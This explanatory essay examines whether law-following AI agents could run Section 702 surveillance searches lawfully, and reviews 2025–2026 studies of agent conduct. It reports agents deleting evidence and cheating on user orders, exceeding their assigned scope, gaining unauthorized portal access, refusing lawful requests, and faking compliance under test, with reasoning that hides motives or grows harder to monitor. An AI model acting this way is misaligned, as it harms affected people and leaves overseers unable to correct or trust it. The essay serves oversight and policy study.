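Where FBI staff misread the query standard, an AI agent's compliance would have depended on whose reading it followed. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whose reading an agent should follow, but they find it more appealing for the agent to predict how a court would rule than to trust its own legal judgment. An agent that trusted its own judgment might act on eccentric conclusions. However, many rules that bind the executive branch never come before a court.

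Section 702 is unusual because a court reviews the program every year and hears about violations. An agent with access to the court's secret opinions could have learned in October 2018 that Judge Boasberg thought FBI staff misunderstood the standard. If told to predict the court's rulings, it might well have refused the later searches for homicide victims, but if told to follow FBI policy, it would have run them. The benefit would have come more from that design choice than from the agent's skill at legal reasoning.

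The Justice Department's answer on whether the FBI's participants filter ran queries depended on how the software worked internally, so legal reasoning alone would not have settled the question. A cautious AI agent could have asked for approval before picking out any American's messages. Keeping its own record of every American it picked out, whether or not the FBI's system counted a query, would have been even more useful. With that record, lawyers could have argued about the definition of a query later and gone back to check the searches.

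A law-following AI agent could have done least about late disclosure, because its refusal to break the law does not inform a court that other people have broken it. The government did not mention the NSA's reviews at the October 2016 hearing, and an agent's refusal to run banned queries would not have changed that.

An agent that drafted the government's reports might have made a difference in other cases. With access to the alert list, it could have refused to write the NSA's false assurance that every foreign number on the list met the suspicion standard. But a lawyer could still have written the assurance herself, and a rule about refusing illegal acts does not clearly require an agent to volunteer facts.

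### The 19,000 donors

Official reviews describe machine learning being used around Section 702 data in the NSA's audits and possibly in the FBI's Query Assistant. It only supports human analysts and reviewers. An agent that ran searches itself would have to make much harder decisions.

Suppose an FBI analyst gives an AI agent the list of 19,000 campaign donors and tells it to search Section 702 data for every name. As in the real case, only eight of the searches would be justified.

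Before it searches, the agent needs to know what connects each donor to a foreign government. It can look in the FBI's case files, but it cannot search Section 702 data for a donor to find the facts that would justify that search. It has to presume that donors in the United States are U.S. persons. Under the current rules, it also needs an attorney's approval for the batch, and it must find out whether a list of campaign donors is sensitive enough to require the Deputy Director's approval too.

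Even this checking is intrusive, because the agent would look into the backgrounds of 19,000 people who had donated to a politician to find eight with foreign ties. The query standard covers only the Section 702 search, so an agent could follow it and still compile a file on every donor.

At this scale, a small error rate also matters a great deal. Suppose the agent correctly identifies all eight justified donors but wrongly clears 1 percent of the others:

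- One percent of 18,992 is about 190 improper searches.
- With the eight proper ones, the agent runs 198 searches, of which 96 percent are improper.
- For fewer than half of its searches to be improper, it would have to wrongly clear fewer than eight people, an error rate below about 0.04 percent.

Even 190 improper searches would be a large improvement on nearly 19,000. But reviewers would count all 198 searches as violations, including the eight that were justified, because one bad term makes a whole batch noncompliant.

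The agent should refuse to search for the other 18,992 donors, but not reject the whole request. It could return the eight names with the facts that support each one and ask the analyst what she knows about the rest. She might answer that the evidence is in a file the agent is not allowed to see. She could get the agent to run almost any search if it takes her word for this, but insisting on proof would block some lawful searches. The agent would do better to pass the question to an attorney who can read the file.

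That works only if the attorney understands the standard. If he approved all 19,000 searches because the campaign was a target of foreign influence, the agent would have to decide whether to overrule an FBI lawyer, and O'Keefe and colleagues do not settle how it should decide.

The agent would also have few people to tell about a search it blocked. It could go to the analyst's supervisor, another FBI attorney or the bureau's auditors, and the FBI could let it contact the Justice Department lawyers who review queries. The agencies must report violations to the court and Congress, but a blocked search is not a violation. Leaking the request to a journalist would probably break the law on classified information, so a law-following agent could not do that.

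The FBI would therefore need to log the agent's refusals and let outside reviewers see the log. Otherwise the analyst could keep rewording her request until the agent accepted it, and nobody would know. The FBI has so far declined to keep even a spreadsheet of the sensitive searches its Deputy Director rejects.

The bureau could also replace an agent that refused too often. If a human official refuses an order, his superiors have to overrule, move or dismiss him, and his colleagues may notice. But engineers could quietly change an agent's instructions in an afternoon. A test before deployment protects against this only if the agent has to pass it again after every significant change.

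Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, uses Spanish investment funds and British unit trusts as a model for AI agents. These funds are not legal persons, but they have legal duties, and regulators must approve them before they operate. An AI agent could need similar approval, with a new review after any major retraining. For Section 702, the surveillance court is the obvious body to give that approval, but an annual review is too slow for software that may change every month. A single change can do a lot of damage, as in November 2020, when a faulty software update caused the FBI to improperly keep more than 72 million items.

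### The agency's own reading of the law

An intelligence agency could train its AI agent to accept a secret interpretation of the law. The NSA used such an interpretation in 2009 to defend the alert list, arguing that the court's limits applied only to "archived" data. An agent that accepted this theory would have kept comparing unapproved numbers with Americans' call records every day and reported that it was following the rules.

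Congress may struggle to prevent this. The president can adopt legal interpretations that bind the executive branch, a power that presidents usually delegate to the Attorney General and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. O'Keefe and colleagues ask, but do not answer, whether Congress could constitutionally require the government to use agents that might refuse to follow such an interpretation.

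Congress could try to reduce the problem by requiring the agent to follow the surveillance court's rulings and report any agency interpretation that seemed to conflict with them. The agent could read the court's classified opinions, which the public cannot. But this works best once the court has ruled on the question, and the court could not reject the "archived" theory until somebody told it about the alert list.

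A rule's wording can also conflict with its purpose. Hernandez Delgado argues that an agent trained on the letter of the law may satisfy the wording while defeating the purpose. If the agent is trained on the spirit of the law, it has to judge what the purpose is, which brings back the disagreements about values that O'Keefe and colleagues hoped to avoid by choosing law as the standard.

In 2011, upstream collection violated the spirit but not the letter of the ban on collecting domestic messages. An AI agent that followed the letter would have kept collecting. If it had followed the spirit instead, it would have stopped collection under targeting procedures that the court had upheld, and the government could fairly have complained that its software was making policy. The safest design is probably an agent that follows the law as the court reads it and reports the conflict to the court.

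Hernandez Delgado's argument goes a little too far, though. Lawyers often work out a statute's purpose from its text and history without agreeing about morality, and a court can correct them if they are wrong. O'Keefe and colleagues can still say that the law has an accepted way to settle disputes, which ethics lacks. Under Section 702, that process is often slow and secret. The FBI and the Justice Department disagreed about the query standard for years before the department issued detailed written guidance.

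### One mistake in every copy

FBI offices that all used the same agent would share its mistakes. O'Keefe and colleagues see a similar risk in the courts, because one judge's mistaken ruling could change the behavior of every law-following agent at once. They suggest that disputes about the law governing these agents should go to panels of district judges chosen at random from around the country. Under Section 702, a single judge already usually decides whether to approve the program's rules for the year.

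Using the same agent everywhere would also make mistakes easier to correct. The FBI spent years retraining staff who had misunderstood the query standard, and some forgot or ignored what they had learned. An engineer could update every copy of an agent in a day, if someone had noticed the mistake.

How much review helps depends on whether the reviewers make the same mistakes as the agent. Three people now review each recorded U.S.-person query. Suppose each of them misses one bad search in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, only one bad search in a thousand gets past all three. If they all miss the same searches because they rely on the same AI model, the second and third reviews add nothing, and one in ten gets through.

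Real reviewers fall somewhere between these extremes. The Justice Department's lawyers already read the FBI auditors' worksheet before they question an FBI agent. An agency that lets AI agents run searches should keep at least one reviewer who does not depend on the same model, and preferably one who has not seen the model's conclusions.

### The cost of refusing

An agent that refuses too much could miss a real threat. The FBI disrupted an infrastructure attack in 2023, but it might have acted too late if an agent had wrongly blocked its search for the suspect. Hernandez Delgado therefore wants tests of law-following to measure how often an agent refuses lawful requests, as well as how often it accepts unlawful ones.

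Strict obedience can also make a bad rule worse. Lawfare describes concerns at the Cambridge workshop that automation could enforce rules more aggressively than legislators intended. The FBI's junk-mail searches, for example, broke the query rules until the surveillance court approved an exception. An agent that followed the old rule would have left the junk mail in place, which would have been acceptable if it had also told someone that the rule prevented the cleanup.

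O'Keefe and colleagues would allow an agent to take some legal risks and to consult a lawyer about hard cases. They worry that consulting a lawyer about every legal question would make agents much less efficient. The loss of efficiency would be smaller for searches about Americans, because an FBI attorney already has to approve almost all of them. At the 2025 level of about 20 search terms a day, an agent that needed approval for each one would be no slower than a human analyst.

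If AI agents made searching so easy that the FBI went back to its 2022 level of about 327 terms a day, the bureau would have to hire more attorneys or let the agent approve some searches itself. It would probably be tempted to let the agent approve them, which would remove the attorney's independent check for those searches just as the total number was growing.

### Who could inspect the agent?

Hernandez Delgado's most serious objection is that an agent might learn "performative compliance", looking law-abiding during tests and behaving differently once oversight weakens. Experimenters have already produced similar behavior in some models. Hernandez Delgado also points out that O'Keefe and colleagues give no technical reason why making an agent follow the law should be easier than making it follow any other set of values.

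They accept much of this, writing that AI agents will not follow the law by default and that current training methods cannot guarantee that they will. They choose law mainly because democratic institutions make it and because it is usually clearer than ethics. Those are good reasons to want law-following agents, but they do not show that anyone can build a reliable one.

Secrecy makes the problem worse because independent researchers, who can test a public chatbot, could not test an NSA agent that worked with classified messages under classified rulings. The public would probably get a summary figure from the government, like the FBI's 98.9 percent compliance rate, with no way to check what the figure left out. The government has withheld the court's March 2026 opinion past the legal deadline, so it might well withhold a bad test result too.

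People with security clearances could still inspect an agent in ways they could never inspect a human analyst. The court's outside advisers or an inspector general could give it the same request a thousand times, changing one fact each time. They could ask it to search for homicide victims, protesters and campaign donors, and see which requests it refused. The government has reported many real violations to the court, and these would make a better test than invented examples. The testers would have to keep some of them out of the agent's training data, or it could memorize the answers. Lawfare lists this leakage of test material into training data among the main risks to AI benchmarks.

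Reviewers could also require the agent to justify each search in a form they can check. At the workshop, computer scientists described argument graphs, which show the steps leading to a legal conclusion and the support for each one. For a Section 702 search, the agent would have to separately support the purpose, the facts and the design of the query, and link each fact to the document behind it. An auditor could then check the case file instead of trusting a well-written explanation.

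None of this would help if the agency tested one version of the agent and used another. Inspectors would need access to the system that searches the data, and a record of every change engineers had made to it since the last test.

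## 2025 to 2026: tests of whether AI agents keep to legal limits

Since 2025, researchers have tested how AI agents respond to unlawful orders and how well they apply a legal rule to facts. The tasks were artificial, such as buying office supplies for an invented company, and newer models have since replaced many of those tested. But several of the studies gave the same task to people, which allows a rough comparison between an agent and the employee it might replace.

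### Orders to cheat and to destroy evidence

In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues had 390 people write instructions for an agent who would report the results of die rolls. Higher reports earned more money. The researchers gave the instructions to 975 other people and to four language models: GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3. In a similar experiment, the agents reported income subject to a tax that went to the Red Cross.

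People carried out only about 25 to 40 percent of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, even though refusing cost them money. The AI models carried out about 60 percent in the tax experiment and 95 percent in the die-roll experiment. The sums were tiny, so people lost little by refusing. The models date from 2023 and 2024.

In the die-roll experiment, every model except GPT-4 still cheated most of the time after a general reminder about fairness and integrity. An explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, added to the end of the user's instructions, worked best. An agency that relied on such explicit bans would need one for each kind of unlawful search, and would have to anticipate searches for homicide victims or campaign donors.

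Köbis and colleagues also found that people cheat more when they can avoid spelling out the cheating. About 95 percent were honest when they reported their own die rolls. When they instead set a machine's goal on a dial running from accuracy to profit, only about 15 percent chose full accuracy. An analyst could likewise tell an agent to find all the foreign influence in a campaign and let it decide whose messages to search. An agent that only checked whether its orders were lawful would not refuse, because nobody would have ordered an unlawful search.

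An order to hide a crime is closer to the abuse that worries O'Keefe and colleagues. Rivasseau (2026), in *I must delete the evidence*, told AI agents at a fictional bank to monitor employees' messages, obey the chief executive and protect profits. The messages suggested that an employee had found evidence of fraud, confronted the executive and ended up bleeding in the basement. The executive then ordered each agent to delete the employee's messages.

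Rivasseau ran 16 models ten times each. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5.2 never obeyed the order to delete evidence. The other 12 each deleted it in at least half of their runs. GPT-5.2 tried to get help for the employee every time, while GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, obeyed every time. Some developers have evidently built models that refuse an obviously criminal order, at least in this one scenario, which a model might have recognized as a test. Hardly any order in the Section 702 record was so obviously illegal.

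### Reading the rule and breaking it anyway

FBI staff mostly went wrong by misapplying a rule, and AI agents do this too. *EU-Agent-Bench* (Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on innocent office requests that an agent could carry out either lawfully or unlawfully under European Union law. The agents acted lawfully 38.1 to 55.3 percent of the time, depending on the model. Adding the text of the relevant law to the instructions of the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, hardly changed its results. The exact rates are uncertain, because in the worst category the agents used the necessary tool in only about 30 percent of runs and the researchers had to discard the rest.

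In *ScrapeBench*, Imperial, Slate and Kolt (2026) told six agents to copy the front pages of 1,626 popular websites that prohibited automated copying. A website can state this rule in its terms of service, in a file of instructions for automated visitors, or both. The researchers also gave 180 people a simpler version of the task, in which participants decided whether to press a button. The table shows how often the agents and the people left a prohibited site alone.

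| | Told only to copy the page | Given links to the rules | Given the full rules and a legal warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Near 0 | 41.5% | 85.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Near 0 | 16.6% | 85.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Near 0 | 4.7% | 62.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | Near 0 | 14.2% | 60.6% |
| Grok 4.2 | 11% | 7.9% | 59.7% |
| Qwen3 Max | Near 0 | 7.6% | 13.8% |
| People | 48.9% | 57.3% | 65.1% |

When GPT-5.2 had the links, it always opened the file for automated visitors and opened the terms of service 82.8 percent of the time, but it usually copied the page anyway. In about 70 percent of the violations that agents explained, they had found no ban in the file and disregarded the terms of service. An agent searching Section 702 data could make the same kind of mistake by confirming that a query meets the query standard but overlooking the separate approval rule. The first full audit showed that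 FBI staff also do this.

The people's scores partly reflect general caution, since even when the rules weren't mentioned, they refused to copy 38.9 percent of the sites that allowed copying.

*Copyright-Bench* (Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt, 2026) found that people were better than AI models at respecting copyright once reminded to do so. The researchers asked 11 models and 176 people to choose pictures for websites, merchandise and slide decks from a mix of free and copyrighted images. When the instructions didn't mention copyright, people chose a copyrighted image about 36 percent of the time and the models about 38 to 50 percent. After a reminder to respect copyright, people chose a copyrighted image in 0 to 6.6 percent of tasks, depending on the type of task, and the models in about 10 to 25 percent. Roughly 15 people did each combination of task and instruction, so 6.6 percent is probably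 one person.

Hui and colleagues examined 100 of the agents' violations. In about 45, the agent never opened the data that contained the copyright notice. In about 25, it saw the notice and went ahead anyway. Some of these agents assumed the user must have bought the rights because the picture was in the project folder, and others inspected so many pictures that they lost track of which ones were restricted. Both mistakes would be serious in a search of intelligence data. An agent is not entitled to search for an American's email just because it is in an FBI database, and an agent checking 19,000 donors would have a lot to keep track of.

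### A manager's permission, a deadline and a small fine

In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) tested what makes an agent abandon a rule it knows. They had 12 models choose a toner cartridge supplier under an environmental regulation. The cheapest supplier charged $2,800 but lacked the environmental certificate, while the cheapest certified one charged $5,200.

When the instructions said the regulation required a certified supplier but mentioned no fine, ten of the models complied every time. Adding that audits were unlikely and the fine was $2,400 cut Gemini 3 Flash's compliance from 100 to 34 percent. Compliance returned to 100 percent when an audit was likely and the fine was larger. This closely matches how O'Keefe and colleagues expect an "AI henchman" to behave. Such behavior would be dangerous in secret surveillance, where violations seldom cost anyone money.

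Overall compliance ranged from 43.5 to 89.5 percent, but these figures understate the agents' compliance. One of the three versions of the regulation was explicitly not mandatory, and Okamoto and colleagues still counted choosing the cheap supplier under that version as noncompliance.

Workplace pressure sharply reduced compliance. In 15 of 48 combinations of model and fine, compliance fell to zero when a manager had given blanket permission to choose any supplier. A deadline had a larger effect, reducing compliance to 9 percent or less in every model when the fine was small. Telling the agents to follow all laws regardless of what users asked restored full compliance in only one model, Qwen 3.5 Flash. These tests used a milder version of the rule, which told the agents that a regulation existed but did not order them to obey it, so they might comply more often with a firmly worded rule.

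FBI managers defended improper searches for months or years, so an agent that deferred to a manager would have repeated them. An agent facing deadlines could also routinely skip the FBI's prior approval by treating every urgent request as an emergency.

Agents also refuse lawful requests. When Imperial and colleagues told agents to ignore websites' rules, Claude Opus 4.6 refused 99.7 percent of requests for prohibited sites and 98.5 percent of requests for permitted ones. It seems to have reacted to the wording without checking what each site allowed. *Blind Refusal* (2026) reports that 18 language model versions refused 75.4 percent of requests to get around rules that were unjust, absurd or illegitimate. An agent that refuses this way might block an analyst who asks for a lawful exception.

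### Going beyond the assignment

An agent can also break the law without being asked to, by acting outside its assignment. In September 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took unrequested actions against targets outside its assigned scope in 29.2 percent of simulated runs. The figure for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was 6.3 percent.

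The testers had switched off OpenAI's filters against dangerous cyber activity, so the public version should do less harm. Astra may also have scored higher partly because it was better at completing such actions. Even so, the comparison gives reason not to assume that a more capable model will stay within its limits more reliably.

OpenAI later shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing a *Wall Street Journal* report, said the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. This is some evidence that testing can stop a bad release, although OpenAI also had to be willing to shelve it. An intelligence agency might find that harder during a crisis.

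Tests before release can't catch every violation, so it also matters how quickly someone notices and reports one. On June 18, 2026, an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI learned of this in August, at least six weeks later, and took another 10 to 40 days to tell the government. It reported the access on September 10, 84 days after it happened.

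FBI auditors, by comparison, check recorded searches for Americans every week. OpenAI's delay in reporting is more like the NSA's late notices to the surveillance court before 2017.

### From toner cartridges to intercepted messages

These experiments are a poor basis for predicting how often an agent would misuse Section 702 data. An agency would give its agent the actual rules, and software could block some actions. But the query standard is harder to apply than a copyright notice, and the facts behind a search may be scattered across case files. The weaknesses seem more likely than the percentages to recur in an intelligence agency, because any agent there will encounter incomplete labels, impatient managers and more than one rule at a time.

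Small tests also say little about rare errors. GPT-5.2 refused to delete evidence in all ten of its runs, but a much less reliable model could have done the same:

- A model that obeyed 26 percent of the time would refuse ten times in a row about once in 20 tries, because 0.74 multiplied by itself ten times is about 0.05.
- To show with 95 percent confidence that an agent's error rate was below the 0.04 percent needed in the donor search, testers would need about 7,500 cases without a single error.

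*ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (Hussain and Vincent, 2026) reports the public test closest to this subject. ChatGPT gave substantive help with 33 of 55 plainly worded surveillance requests. But it was answering questions as a chatbot, not searching a database, and the study did not ask it to decide whether a particular search was lawful. Hussain and Vincent note that the established tests of harmful behavior do not treat surveillance as a separate subject, apart from one that includes it among seven political topics.

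Most tests of agents also check the result rather than the steps. *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (2026) introduces a test of whether agents follow required procedures, and says no earlier test checked this systematically from start to finish. The steps matter under Section 702 because a search that finds a terrorist is still unlawful if the analyst had no specific facts to justify it.

No public test appears to have an agent apply the query standard to a database of private messages. None seems to cover what the agent does when the FBI and the Justice Department disagree about the standard, or whether it notices that a filter counts as a query. Researchers could build a rough test with invented messages, since the standard and many examples of searches that failed it are public. The test would miss whatever the government has redacted, and according to Lawfare, even complete judicial opinions often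 leave out part of the reasoning behind them.

### What auditors could learn from an agent's records

An FBI employee justifies a search to an auditor in a few written sentences and may not remember the rest. An agent's log could show every file it opened and every search it ran, in order. Köbis and colleagues suggest that giving a task to a machine may leave more evidence than giving it to a person. In the copyright experiment, the logs showed which agents had never looked at the copyright notice. An auditor could use similar logs to check whether an agent had opened the case file that supposedly justified a search.

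An agent's explanation of its own conduct is less dependable. Okamoto and colleagues classified 6,743 choices of an uncertified supplier and found that the agent mentioned the regulation in 96 percent of them, so an auditor could find most of these violations by reading the explanations. But many of the agents were answering users who had pressed them to break the rule. In the basic tests, which had no such pressure, agents failed to mention the regulation in 7 to 27 percent of violations, depending on the model. The agents that copied prohibited websites explained themselves even less, giving a reason in only 535 of the 1,260 violations that Imperial and colleagues examined.

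Even a full explanation of an agent's actions may not give the real reason for them. Hernandez Delgado warns that a model can leave out or reword steps in its written reasoning to hide why it acted. People can also hide their reasons, and an auditor cannot read an FBI employee's private thoughts at all. An agent's written reasoning is therefore still worth keeping as a source of leads, such as a remark that a rule probably does not apply.

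That advantage may not last. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor. An agency that audited its agent mainly by reading the agent's reasoning could lose much of its oversight when it upgraded the model. Auditors could still rely on a record of the agent's searches after the upgrade, provided the database created the record automatically and the agent could not alter it.
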